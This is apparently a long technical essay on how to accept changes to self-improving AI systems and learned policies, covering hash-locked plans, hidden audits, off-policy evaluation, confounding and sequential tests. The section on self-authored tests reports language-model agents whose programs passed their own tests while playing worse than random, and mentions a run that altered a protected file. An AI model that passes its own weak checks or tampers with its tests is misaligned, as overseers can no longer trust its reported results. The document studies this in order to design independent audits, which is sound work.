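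The FDA's guidance for AI software, first finalised in December 2024, recommends a modification plan with three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second sets out how the maker will collect data, retrain the software, test each new version against acceptance criteria, and release it. The third assesses benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes, and compares the modified device with the unmodified one. A change outside the plan may need a new application. The approval thus covers a procedure for making certain changes, and each new version must still pass its own test.

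### Making the plan binding

A registration document may say it was written before the results when it was not. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) discloses that one analysis in the project was registered a day after the result existed, in a document stating that the registration came first. The project has since withdrawn that document.

A better method uses a *hash*, a short code calculated from a file's contents. Changing one character changes the code, so publishing the hash before the test lets anyone check later that the file hasn't changed. Ding and Feng built this check into their software, which would not start unless 167 files matched their recorded hashes. The software also checked the prompts, the models' identities and the computing environment. Ding and Feng locked the analysis code later, while the experiments were running but before any score existed.

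They also had to commit to the hidden test sites without revealing them. A *seed*, the starting number for a random generator, determined the sites. The researchers published a hash of the seed combined with secret text, called a salt. If they had hashed the seed alone, an outsider could have tried likely seeds until one matched. If the researchers ever release the seed and salt, anyone can check that they did not change the sites afterward.

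The lock did not cover the pre-registration documents, which the researchers had uploaded before the run but whose hashes they recorded only afterwards. The lock should cover the acceptance rule, because that is the file somebody with disappointing results would most want to change.

A hash does not show how many tests were run. An owner could lock twenty plans with hashes, run them all and publish only the one that passed. The remedy is a log that records every attempt when it starts, stored where the people running the tests cannot delete entries. The log should also show that the owner fixed the candidate before seeing its final score.

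### Who holds the test

In a self-changing system, the agent may write its own tests. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, using seven language models and five Atari games. Each model wrote a program to play a game and tests for that program, then revised both over ten rounds. The researchers scored the final programs on hidden games, where the controls could behave differently, such as by repeating the previous action.

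All 35 final programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 of them played worse than a random player. Six of those 15 were Pong programs that lost by the maximum 21 points, which is barely worse than random play's average loss of 20.7. The other nine are better evidence that a high score on a program's own tests doesn't guarantee good play. GPT-5.5's Seaquest program passed its own tests perfectly but scored zero points in the game, where random play scores 68.

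The researchers then added a hidden audit called SEAL. After each round, it plays the candidate and the incumbent on secret games, and it rejects the candidate if its score is lower by more than a set tolerance. SEAL has four conditions:

- The agent cannot choose the audit games.
- It cannot see the games or the scores.
- It learns only whether the audit accepted its candidate.
- After a rejection, the system restores both the old program and the old tests.

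On the game Breakout, all six models ended with higher average scores under SEAL than without protection. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, rose from 7.9 to 30.0. Two other rules constrained only the agent's own tests. One prohibited weakening the tests, and the other required the program to beat a trivial baseline. Under each of these rules, four of the six models did worse than with no protection.

Showing the agent its audit scores lowered the final result for five models and left the sixth unchanged. The individual numbers are uncertain because there were only three runs per model. Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, for example, averaged 35.1 with hidden scores and 12.7 with visible ones, but its hidden-score runs spanned about 52 points.

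The hidden audit may account for only a minor part of this improvement. In a smaller comparison, the researchers gave four models the same number of proposals under each rule. The average final score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 with a gate that used the agent's own tests and kept the old version after a failure, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain in this comparison therefore came from being able to reject a change at all, and the hidden audit added a smaller amount.

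The audit can also be wrong. In one run it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2, while the score on the separate hidden evaluation fell from 17.6 to 13.8. The tolerance is another weakness, because many small losses can add up over a long run.

Guo and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for wanting outside evidence. For any rule that uses only what the agent can see:

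false rejection rate + false acceptance rate ≥ 1 − D

Here D measures how much the distribution of visible evidence differs between good and bad candidates, from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely distinct). If D is 0.2, the two error rates add up to at least 80%, so at least one of them is 40% or more. Interpreting the agent's own tests more strictly cannot add information they lack, though the tests can still be useful.

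The test should therefore be held by a person or system that the proposer cannot influence, preferably one that gains nothing if the change is accepted. In a small team, this could be a colleague who keeps the test cases in an account that the agent cannot access. Ning and colleagues go further and assume that the person making the claim may try to cheat. Formal use of their protocol requires an independent authority to approve the plan, hold the sealed test and secure the records.

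### The Discovery Certification Protocol

The Discovery Certification Protocol combines a registered plan with up to three tests, called gates. Ning and colleagues designed it for AI agents that do research, but its questions also apply to a policy that a system has learned by experiment.

In one audit, an agent had to learn how four on/off choices in a data-processing program affected predictions about yachts. It knew the results for two of the 16 combinations, could measure eight more and had to predict the other six. Its score depended on how accurately its completed table of results showed the effect of changing each choice.

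Gate 1 tests whether the result is useful and is the closest of the gates to an ordinary acceptance test. The lower confidence bound on the agent's gain over a baseline must be at least 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, the smallest useful gain in the plan. The agent scored 0.77 on the sealed test and the baseline scored 0, so the agent passed.

Gate 2 tests whether a similar agent could have reached the result without the experiments. The researchers ran 96 fresh agents with the same model, budget and starting information, including any web pages the original agent had read, but without its history or any new measurements. The fresh agents could use any valid method, and a single one scoring within 0.05 of the original would have refuted the claim. None did, and the best scored 0.46. If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the upper bound on the chance of success, with a 1% error allowance,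 is 1 − 0.01^(1/*n*). For 96 attempts this is 4.7%, just under the registered limit of 5%.

This kind of gate can reject a real improvement. In another case, a fresh agent scored 0.936 on a packing problem, compared with the original's 0.935. The original solution still beat its baseline, but the claim that it had depended on the experiments failed.

The fresh agents might also fail because of a technical fault, so the researchers ran 45 *positive controls*, which should succeed if the equipment works. All 45 succeeded. In the yacht audit, however, the controls only copied a marker from one file to another, which showed that the agents could read and write files but not that they had searched well for a solution. The fresh agents also lacked the eight measurements that went straight into the original agent's table. Adding those alone would have raised the baseline from 0 to 0.30, so some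 of the difference came from the design of the task.

The optional Gate 3 tests whether the feedback caused the improvement. The researchers started 30 pairs of runs from the same point. One run in each pair received true measurements, and the other received only a message that no measurement was available. The lower confidence bound on the difference in success rates had to reach 0.30. Another 60 pairs compared two uninformative messages on problems with known answers, to check that the wording of the message did not affect the results.

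In the yacht audit, nine of the 30 runs with true feedback reached the original level, and none of the others did. The confidence interval ran from −0.08 to 0.57, so the required effect was not proven. One control run had also altered a protected file, which left that check incomplete. The verdict was a pass on the first two gates and "inconclusive" on the third.

The registered plan divides a total error allowance of 5% among the gates and controls. Two of the other audits passed all three gates on artificial tasks and cost $54 and $61 in model fees. The researchers ran every audit themselves, so none of the results has the independent approval that the protocol requires for a formal certificate.

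### Mistakes that a lock preserves

A lock shows that nobody changed the plan, but the plan or the software may already contain a mistake. Partway through the greenhouse study, Ding and Feng found that the software passed settings to a prediction tool in the wrong order. The mistake roughly doubled the tool's error on development data and weakened the standard optimisation program that the study used as a comparison.

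The researchers locked a corrected version, reran all 192 runs of the comparison program, and repeated the affected parts of 26 language-model runs. The comparison program's average score rose from 31.10 to 33.62, and its lead over one of the models, GLM-5.3 Flash, grew from 1.43 (p = 0.29) to 3.99 (p < 0.001). The researchers made the correction after some results existed, which normally invites suspicion, but they published both sets of results, and the locks show which files they changed.

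Dong's project tested whether a clearer specification would help a language model find faults in programs. The model was supposed to read the same faulty program with the original specification, a clarified one, and a placebo of similar length. In 384 readings, the software supplied the wrong program because it looked programs up by problem, and some problems had more than one. Every automatic check still passed, because each tested whether the program was identical across the three conditions, and it was.

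The AI agent that ran the study for Dong found the mistake while reading a results sheet, where a program gave the answer that the hidden tests supposedly rejected. The software could have caught this earlier with a known-answer check, by running each displayed program against the hidden tests before the first reading and confirming that it failed.

Another of Dong's experiments shows the same limit of consistency checks. An automatic check compared the numbers in research reports with the underlying files. It caught all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared everywhere. A language model that read the reports and code flagged 23 of those 25, usually because it had worked out the correct answer itself. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that the project had built to be correct, and eight of those flags pointed to real mistakes in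 how they were built.

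## Estimating a candidate's value from logged data

The shop in the last section could test its new prompt by having both prompts answer 800 fresh requests. Some candidates are too dangerous or too slow to test that way. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) gives the examples of crop management and clinical tests, where an outcome may take years to appear. It also mentions software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly.

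The owner may still have a log of what the incumbent did and how each case turned out. *Off-policy evaluation* estimates the value of one policy from records that other policies produced. Early methods gave an estimate without a measure of its reliability. *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) added a lower confidence bound, so an owner could use the estimate to decide whether to run the candidate.

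### Importance weighting

A log never shows what would have happened if the incumbent had acted differently. *Importance weighting* works around this by counting some records more than others. If the candidate would take a recorded action more often than the logging policy did (the policy that produced the log), that record counts for more. For a log of *n* cases:

estimated value = (1/n) × Σ rewardᵢ × π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π₀(aᵢ | xᵢ)

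Here xᵢ is the recorded situation, aᵢ is the action taken, π is the candidate's probability of taking that action and π₀ is the logging policy's.

Weighting the records in the support system's log of easy and hard cases gives an estimate for the candidate that always chooses A. The candidate never chooses B, so the B records get a weight of zero. The logging policy chose A in 80% of easy cases, so each easy A record gets a weight of 1/0.8, or 1.25. It chose A in 20% of hard cases, so each hard A record gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5. The 360 easy successes then count as 450 and the 30 hard ones as 150. The total is 600 successes in 1,000 cases, or 0.60, which is the correct value.

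Now suppose the log does not record difficulty. The logging policy chose A in half of all cases, so every A record gets a weight of 2. The 390 successes count as 780, and the estimate is 0.78. The missing variable causes the error, even though the formula is the same and the probability of one half is accurate. Easy cases make up 80% of the A records, and equal weights leave that share unchanged.

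The method also needs the logging policy to have taken the candidate's actions. If the incumbent had never used A on hard cases, those cases would add nothing to the estimate for "always A", which would be 0.45.

Even a correct estimate can be noisy. When the log records difficulty, the estimate of 0.60 has a standard error of about 3.1 percentage points. Running A on 1,000 live cases would reduce the standard error to about 1.5 points, so this log is about as precise as 250 live cases.

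The noise gets much worse when a policy makes a chain of decisions, because the weight is then the product of the ratios for every decision. Suppose the candidate always takes an action that the incumbent takes half the time. Over ten decisions, about one recorded run in 1,024 matches the candidate throughout. That run gets a weight of 1,024 and the others get zero. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, note that the variance of such estimates grows exponentially with the length of the chain.

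### High Confidence Policy Improvement

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, turned importance weighting into an acceptance rule. The owner chooses an error level, such as 5%, and a minimum performance, usually an estimate of the incumbent's. The procedure then has four steps:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded runs in a training set and the rest in a test set.
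2. Search for a single candidate using only the training set. Among the policies that look likely to pass the later test, pick the one with the best predicted performance.
3. Weight the runs in the test set and calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's value.
4. Return the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the incumbent.

The split guards against selection, because the search may compare thousands of policies but the procedure uses the test set on only one.

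With few records, the search tends to find a policy that looks excellent in training and then fails the test. Thomas and colleagues address this by searching only among mixtures of a new policy and the incumbent. In an equal mixture, for example, an action that the incumbent takes 40% of the time must have a probability between 20% and 70%. Their procedure sets the proportions by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting on part of the training set and checking on the rest.

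The researchers compared three ways to calculate the bound. The first, a concentration inequality, requires no assumption about the shape of the data but gives a very conservative bound. The second is an ordinary t-test, and the third is a bootstrap, which estimates the uncertainty by resampling the data. The t-test and the bootstrap need less data, but their error rates can exceed the stated level.

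On Mountain Car, a standard simulated task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill, the cautious bound never allowed a change with 50 recorded runs, but did with 900. When the researchers applied the procedure repeatedly, the bootstrap version found improvements with as few as 50 runs. The bootstrap version wrongly approved a policy in less than 0.6% of cases on Mountain Car, and never did so in a small grid world or in a simulation built from a large company's advertising data.

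In the two-action log, this rule controls errors due to chance but does not protect against a confounder that the log omits. Suppose the test set has 800 cases in the same proportions as the table, with difficulty recorded. "Always B" has an estimated value of 0.675 and a lower bound of about 0.59. That bound is below the incumbent's value of 0.645, so the rule keeps the incumbent, although B is better. The test set would need about 6,500 cases before the bound typically reached 0.645. If the log omits difficulty, "always A" has an estimated value of 0.78 and a lower bound of about 0.72, so the rule accepts a change that lowers the true success rate to 0.60.

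The minimum is a fixed number, so a candidate slightly worse than the incumbent can pass if the owner has underestimated the incumbent's value. The guarantee also assumes that the future resembles the past, and Thomas and colleagues point out that advertisers often retrain daily because it doesn't.

The guarantee also applies to only one acceptance at a time. The original paper stated that the chance of accepting at least one bad policy over any number of rounds was at most twice the error level. In *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, Thomas (2017) corrected this limit to the error level times the number of rounds. At a 5% error level, the limit is therefore 50% after ten rounds and 100%, which is no guarantee, after twenty.

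The rule also favours small changes. Cohen, Yu and Wright (2018), in *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement*, explain that importance weighting gives less noisy estimates for candidates that resemble the logging policy, so they pass more easily than equally good candidates that behave differently. They suggest running several different policies that have passed, so that the next log covers more kinds of behaviour.

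Hu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability*, use the bootstrap version to decide when a driving planner may update itself. They describe the result as "monotonic performance enhancement", but the test cannot guarantee this because each update still has some chance of making the planner worse. They also keep a rule-based driving policy, which takes over when the learned one does not outperform it.

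### Keeping the incumbent where evidence is thin

High Confidence Policy Improvement accepts or rejects a candidate as a whole. *Baseline bootstrapping*, the method of Laroche and colleagues, instead builds a candidate that departs from the incumbent only where the log has enough examples. It counts how often each action appears in each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy copies the incumbent's probability for that action. The new policy gives all remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

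For example, suppose the incumbent chooses A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%, and the log has too few examples of C. The new policy still chooses C 10% of the time, and it chooses the better of A and B for the other 90%. A variant lets the new policy reduce the probability of a rare action but not increase it. It did better in most of the experiments, but there is no proof that it is safe.

For the main version, Laroche and colleagues proved that, with probability 1 − δ, the new policy is worse than the incumbent by no more than:

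ζ = [4V / (1 − γ)] × √[(2/N) × ln(2SA × 2^S / δ)] − estimated gain

Here V is the largest possible return, γ is the discount applied to future rewards, N is the threshold, and S and A are the numbers of situations and actions. One of the experiments used a grid with 25 situations, four actions and a discount of 0.95. For that grid, with a threshold of 20 and a 5% error level, the formula allows a loss of more than 100, although no policy can score above 1. The guarantee is therefore too weak to show that the method is safe at practical thresholds, and the evidence that it is safe there is experimental.

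That evidence is fairly good. In the grid experiment, the incumbent scored 0.4 and the best possible policy 0.6. The researchers ran the experiment 100,000 times, generating a new dataset and training on it each time. Ordinary learning from the log beat the incumbent on average, but it fairly often produced a very bad policy, even from large logs. The incumbent took some actions so rarely that the log had only one or two examples of them, and a lucky outcome made these actions look excellent. With baseline bootstrapping, the average score of the worst 1% of runs was generally at least as high as the incumbent's.

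The older procedure was nearly as safe in this experiment but improved less. However, the researchers had tuned it for performance and set its error level to 90%, so the comparison is weak evidence of how it would perform at 5%.

In a simulated helicopter task, ordinary learning produced policies that did worse on average than the incumbent, while baseline bootstrapping produced policies that did better. On randomly generated problems with a bad incumbent and little data, ordinary learning outperformed baseline bootstrapping because almost any change was an improvement.

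In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) use a different sign of weak evidence, disagreement among policies that look almost equally good. Their method finds the policy that looks best on half of the training data, then collects all the policies that look nearly as good. Each of these can abstain on cases where its choice differs from that of the best-looking policy. The method then uses the other half of the data to choose one of the abstaining policies, with a small bonus for each abstention.

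An acceptance rule based on this uses the incumbent for every case on which the new policy abstains. It accepts the combined policy only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement over the incumbent, estimated on held-out data, is above zero. Sawarni and colleagues try several bonus sizes, from small to large, and accept the first policy that passes. They divide the error level by the number of bonuses to account for the extra attempts.

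The abstaining policy differs from baseline bootstrapping when data are plentiful but two actions are almost equally good. Baseline bootstrapping would switch to whichever action looks slightly better in the log, while the abstaining policy would tend to leave the decision to the incumbent.

Using synthetic data, Sawarni and colleagues compared their abstaining rule with two versions of High Confidence Policy Improvement and with a simpler rule that tests only the best-looking policy. Over more than 2,000 repetitions, their rule kept false acceptances at or below the 5% level. The simpler rule did best with 500 cases or fewer, probably because theirs has to divide the data so many times. With 1,000 or more cases, their rule found improvements more often, and the improvements were larger.

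Neither method detects a missing confounder. If the support system's log omits difficulty, it still has 500 examples of each action, more than any reasonable threshold would require, so the threshold method would not keep the incumbent's choices. Every policy that looks nearly as good as the best would favour A, so the abstaining policy would not abstain either. Sawarni and colleagues explicitly assume that the log contains everything that influenced both the action and the outcome.

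Logs of human decisions often break this assumption, and they also don't record the probability of each action. Simão and colleagues show that baseline bootstrapping can estimate those probabilities from how often each action appears, with an extra allowance for error that shrinks as the log grows. The estimate describes the recorded situations correctly, but it cannot account for a clue that the doctor or shopkeeper saw but that is missing from the log.

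### How strong would a hidden confounder have to be?

Hidden confounding once misled doctors about hormone replacement therapy. Kallus and Zhou (2018) describe in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* how an observational study suggested that the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40% to 50%. In the parallel randomised trial, researchers stopped the treatment early because the disease had become dangerously common among the women receiving it. Prescriptions later fell by 80%.

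A log cannot show whether it omits something important. *Sensitivity analysis* asks instead how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to erase the apparent gain. Kallus and Zhou measure its strength with a number called Γ (gamma). Let *p* be the probability of the logged action given what the log records, and *q* the true probability once the hidden factor is included. The model assumes that:

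1/Γ ≤ [q / (1 − q)] / [p / (1 − p)] ≤ Γ

In other words, knowing the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of the action by at most Γ. If Γ is 1, there is no hidden confounding. The correct weight, 1/q, must then lie between these limits:

1 + (1/p − 1)/Γ and 1 + Γ(1/p − 1)

In the support system's log without difficulty, *p* is 0.5, so the limits are 1 + 1/Γ and 1 + Γ. The worst case for "always A" is that its 390 successes deserve the lowest weight and its 110 failures the highest. Dividing by the total weight, as Kallus and Zhou do, gives a simple result:

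worst-case value of "always A" = 390 / (390 + 110Γ)

The incumbent's value needs no weighting because it is the success rate in the log, 64.5%. The worst-case value of "always A" falls to 64.5% when Γ is about 1.95. A hidden factor that doubled the odds of choosing A in some cases and halved them in others could therefore erase the whole 13.5-point gain.

Difficulty was a stronger confounder than that. The overall odds of choosing A were 1 to 1, but they were 4 to 1 in easy cases and 1 to 4 in hard ones, so Γ was 4. An owner who suspected a confounder even half as strong would have kept the incumbent.

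*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) derives a tighter bound for the same model. In this example, the correct weights for the 500 A cases must average exactly 2, because those cases have to represent all 1,000. Enforcing this rules out some of the worst combinations of weights and raises the break-even point to about 2.2.

| Γ | Range of possible weights | Worst-case value, Kallus and Zhou | Worst-case value, tighter bound |
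|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.780 | 0.780 |
| 1.5 | 1.67 to 2.5 | 0.703 | 0.725 |
| 2 | 1.5 to 3 | 0.639 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 1.33 to 4 | 0.542 | 0.560 |
| 4 | 1.25 to 5 | 0.470 | 0.488 |

These figures ignore sampling error, and accounting for it would lower the bounds further. The analysis also doesn't identify the better action. When Γ is 4, neither "always A" nor "always B" is certain to beat the incumbent, so the owner keeps the incumbent and misses the real three-point gain from B.

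Kallus and Zhou search for the policy with the best worst-case gain over the incumbent, rather than checking a single candidate. If the incumbent is among the policies searched and Γ is large enough, the chosen policy will be no worse than the incumbent, apart from sampling error. In a test on data built partly from the hormone study and its trial, learning from the confounded data in the usual way caused harm, while their method could still find improvements.

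Γ is hard to choose because the log does not determine it. Kallus and Zhou suggest leaving out a recorded variable, such as age, and measuring how much the probabilities of treatment change. The owner can then ask whether the log might be missing something as influential as age. Answering that still takes judgement, but the question is easier to argue about than a general worry that something may be missing.

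Methods that protect against confounding can perform worse than standard ones when confounding is weak. In simulations by Hess and colleagues, with Γ (the assumed strength of confounding) set to its true value of 2, standard importance weighting improved on a random policy by 1.31 units, while their own method improved on it by 1.12. When the true value was 6, the standard method's gain fell to 0.09, compared with 0.40 for Kallus and Zhou's method and 0.89 for the new one.

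They also used a real randomised trial of stroke treatments. To create hidden confounding, they deleted 60% of the untreated patients with above-average blood pressure and 60% of the aspirin patients with below-average blood pressure, then removed blood pressure from the data. Their method produced the best treatment policy, with Γ set to 24. Deletions of that size should change the odds of treatment by a factor of only two or three, so the best setting was far from the actual strength of the confounding. The researchers could see which setting worked because they had the full trial to check against, which an owner with only a log would not have.

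Hess and colleagues criticise Kallus and Zhou's method because it quickly returns to the baseline policy as Γ rises. The criticism is fair if the aim is to find the best treatment policy. But this behaviour is closer to what an acceptance rule should do, since a strong suspicion of confounding is a good reason to keep the incumbent. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) treats worst-case value and worst-case improvement as separate objectives, and worst-case improvement is more relevant to an acceptance rule.

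For sequences of decisions, *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies the same limit on the odds to the action taken in each state.

### A treatment policy for sepsis

The AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018, is a well-known attempt to learn a medical policy from records. It learned from intensive-care data how to treat sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Every four hours, it chose one of 25 combinations of doses of fluid and drugs that raise blood pressure. Using importance weighting, the researchers estimated that its policy was better than the doctors' own. In a second set of hospital records, deaths were lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its recommendations.

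That second finding is weaker evidence than it looks. Doctors can see signs of severe illness that the records omit, and they may give patients with those signs unusual doses. These patients would die more often even if the recommended doses were no better.

In 2019, Gottesman and colleagues published guidelines for this kind of research in the same journal. They advised readers to ask whether the system had access to every variable that influenced the doctors, how many records effectively supported the estimate, and whether the policy would behave as intended on future patients. Jeter and colleagues examined the AI Clinician's treatment recommendations for individual patients and questioned whether it had learned the best strategy. Komorowski and colleagues published a longer explanation of their methods the same year.

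An estimate for a policy that strictly followed recommendations like these would depend on very few patients. Three days of treatment contain 18 four-hour decisions. If doctors chose the recommended combination half the time, independently at each decision, only about one patient in 262,000 would receive the recommended treatment throughout, and the study had about 96,000 admissions. A hidden difference between those few patients and the rest, which a randomised trial would remove, could produce the apparent benefit.

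## Comparing one candidate with the incumbent on fresh tests

Comparisons based on logged data are uncertain because whoever chose the action for each case may have had reasons that the log omits. A fresh test avoids this problem by running both the candidate and the incumbent on every case, so neither gets an easier set. This *paired comparison* works whenever running one policy on a case doesn't change the case for the other, as with stored requests, programming problems or simulated games.

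### The sign test

Suppose each answer is either right or wrong. Only the cases that one policy gets right and the other gets wrong provide evidence about which is better. A *win* is a case that only the candidate gets right, and a *loss* is one that only the incumbent gets right. The measured gain is the number of wins minus the number of losses, divided by the total number of cases.

The p-value of 0.19 for the 40-task test came from the exact *sign test*, which treats disagreements as fair coin tosses. For W wins and L losses, it calculates:

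p = probability of at least W heads in W + L fair tosses

*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses this test to decide whether a self-improving system may adopt a new version of a model. With 12 wins and three losses, p is 0.018 whether the 15 disagreements came from 40 cases or 4,000. But the measured gain is 22.5 percentage points on 40 cases and about 0.2 points on 4,000, so the plan's smallest useful gain still matters.

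Many evaluations instead use error bars that assume a normal distribution, which are too narrow on small tests. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of a single model and found that with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time. The exact sign test avoids the approximation but loses a little power. The choice of test can change the conclusion, so it belongs in the registered plan. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) describes two models that differed by 0.46 points on 10,042 questions. The approximate paired test gave p = 0.049, and the exact one gave p = 0.054.

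### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the owner wants an 80% chance of detecting a true gain of two points, with an error level of 5%. Wu and colleagues give a sample size that is enough whatever the pattern of scores:

n > (2/δ²) × (√ln(1/α) + √ln(1/β))²

Here δ is the true gain, α is the error level and β is the chance of missing the gain, so power is 1 − β. With δ = 0.02, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2, the formula gives about 45,000 cases.

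An owner who knows how often the two policies disagree can use a much smaller test. If *d* is the share of cases on which they disagree, the approximate requirement is:

n ≈ (z_α + z_β)² × (d − δ²) / δ²

The two z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 and 0.842 here. If the policies disagree on 10% of cases, the owner needs about 1,550 cases. Kotawala uses a two-sided test, which can also detect a loss and would require about 1,950 cases.

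Both formulas apply to paired scores, so pairing alone does not explain the difference between 45,000 and 1,550. A factor of about ten comes from knowing that the policies agree on 90% of cases, and a factor of about three comes from the general bound being conservative. If the owner tested each policy on separate cases and both succeeded about 70% of the time, the test would need about 6,400 cases for each policy, rather than 1,550 shared cases. In 40 comparisons between real language models, Kotawala found that a paired test needed a median of 2.15 times fewer questions than an unpaired one. Pairing may save more when the change is a small edit to a prompt, which probably changes fewer answers than a switch to another model.

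Disagreement also affects how to read a finished test. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) describes a comparison on 200 questions with 18 wins and 17 losses. With that much disagreement, the test had 80% power only for gains of at least 8.3 points. Other changes in the same study altered only 2.5% to 7.5% of answers, which lowered the threshold to about 3 to 5.5 points. A 3-point gain from one of those changes was therefore better evidence than a 3.5-point gain from a change that altered many answers.

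The disagreement rate is hard to guess before the test. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes a solution from clinical trials, which often use a close relative of the sign test. Partway through a trial, the researchers count the disagreements without learning which treatment won them, then recalculate the sample size. An owner could do the same without seeing whether the candidate is ahead.

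Published scores often come from tests that are too small. Kotawala checked 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that for 11 of them, including all seven that differed by two points or less, the test had too few questions to detect the displayed gap with 80% power. Sample-size calculators can add to the problem. Many are for unpaired tests, and the obvious adjustment for pairing is wrong in three of the five calculators that Kotawala tried. In one example, the adjustment gave 515 cases when the correct number was 1,028.

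### Three sources of noise

A disagreement rate of 10% is low for language models, which usually generate text partly at random and so may answer the same question differently each time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Two runs of the same policy would then disagree on a third of the questions. At that rate, detecting a two-point gain would take about 5,100 cases.

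The remedy is to have each policy answer every case several times and average the scores. In another of Miller's examples, which has 198 questions, increasing the answers per question from one to ten lowers the smallest gain the test can detect with 80% power from 13.2 points to 7.5. More than ten answers would help only slightly, because most of the remaining noise comes from the choice of questions. Ten answers to each of 100 questions still count as 100 observations, not 1,000.

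*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared the noise from random variation in models' answers with the noise from the choice of questions. Across many pairs of models, the variation in answers usually mattered more in paired comparisons. On a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models must differ by 11 points to reach p < 0.05 in an unpaired test with one answer to each question. Either pairing the results by question or averaging several answers to each question reduces this to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

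Wang also used 500 software-repair tasks to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one answer per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors. When Wang averaged each task's score over five consecutive saved versions from each run, the difference rose to 3.5 standard errors. The averaged result is stronger evidence about the two runs, but not about any one saved version.

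Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by lowering the model's *temperature*, the setting that controls its randomness, unless the model will run at the lower temperature in use. In one of Miller's examples, reducing the temperature to zero raises the average score from two thirds to three quarters, so the test no longer measures the policy that people will use.

Averaged scores also need a different test. A candidate could do slightly better on most cases and much worse on a few, so it would pass the sign test but have a lower average. The owner should calculate the difference in score on each case and use the standard error of those differences. The owner can also bet on the differences directly, as described below.

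Test cases may be related, as when several questions are about the same passage. Miller found that allowing for this tripled the standard error on one reading test. Kotawala applied the same idea to a test with 14 school and university subjects. The number of questions needed to compare one pair of models rose from 432 to 13,621, because the gap between the models came mostly from a few subjects. A shop that tests a support agent should therefore treat messages from the same customer as one group.

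The third source is training, because changing a recipe's random seed produces a different model. Wang compared models that differed only in their seeds and found that, on one benchmark, they differed significantly more often than chance would explain. A lucky seed can produce a model that really is better, so judging a recipe takes several training runs.

Leaving out a source of noise makes the error bars too narrow. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small. With standard errors that small, a nominal 5% test would accept a candidate no better than the incumbent 16% to 26% of the time. The paper checks for this problem by comparing two samples from the same model. If the test often shows a difference, its error bars are wrong.

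### Why repeated looks inflate the error rate

The sign test assumes that the owner fixed the number of cases in advance and analyses the results once. Suppose the candidate is only as good as the incumbent and the owner runs the test once, after 15 disagreements. The candidate needs at least 12 wins to pass at the 5% level, which happens 1.8% of the time. If the owner instead checks after every disagreement and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, the chance of a false acceptance within 15 disagreements rises to 7.9%. For example, the owner would accept the candidate after five straight wins, even if it would have lost the next ten disagreements.

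The error rate keeps growing because each check is another chance for a useless change to pass. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that continuous checking can more than double the error rate by 10,000 observations. If there is no limit on the number of observations, the ordinary test is certain to pass a useless change eventually. *Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences in an Enterprise A/B Testing Platform* (2023) reports the same pattern in 10,000 simulated tests of two identical versions.

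Checking results early is tempting because it can save time and money. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 56% admitted deciding whether to collect more data after checking for significance. The paper recommends tests that remain valid whenever the researcher stops, rather than a ban on this practice.

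### Building an e-process from bets

An *e-process* is a running measure of evidence that the owner may inspect at any time without raising the error rate. It works like the winnings of a gambler who bets that the candidate is better:

1. Start with a wealth of 1.
2. At each disagreement, bet half the current wealth on the candidate. A win multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss multiplies it by 0.5.
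3. Ignore cases on which the policies agree.
4. Accept the candidate if the wealth reaches 20. If the cases run out first, keep the incumbent.

If the candidate is no better, wins are no more likely than losses, so the gambler's average wealth stays at or below 1, whatever rule the gambler uses for stopping. A gambler who always stopped at 20 would average more than 1 if the wealth reached 20 in more than one game in 20, so the chance of ever accepting the candidate is at most 5%. This result is called Ville's inequality.

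Twelve wins and three losses bring the wealth to 1.5¹² × 0.5³, or 16.2, so the owner cannot yet accept the candidate unless an early streak had already taken it past 20. A thirteenth win raises the wealth to 24.3, and the candidate passes. A sign test fixed in advance at 15 disagreements would already have accepted the candidate, with p = 0.018. The threshold of 20 requires more evidence because the owner is free to stop at any time.

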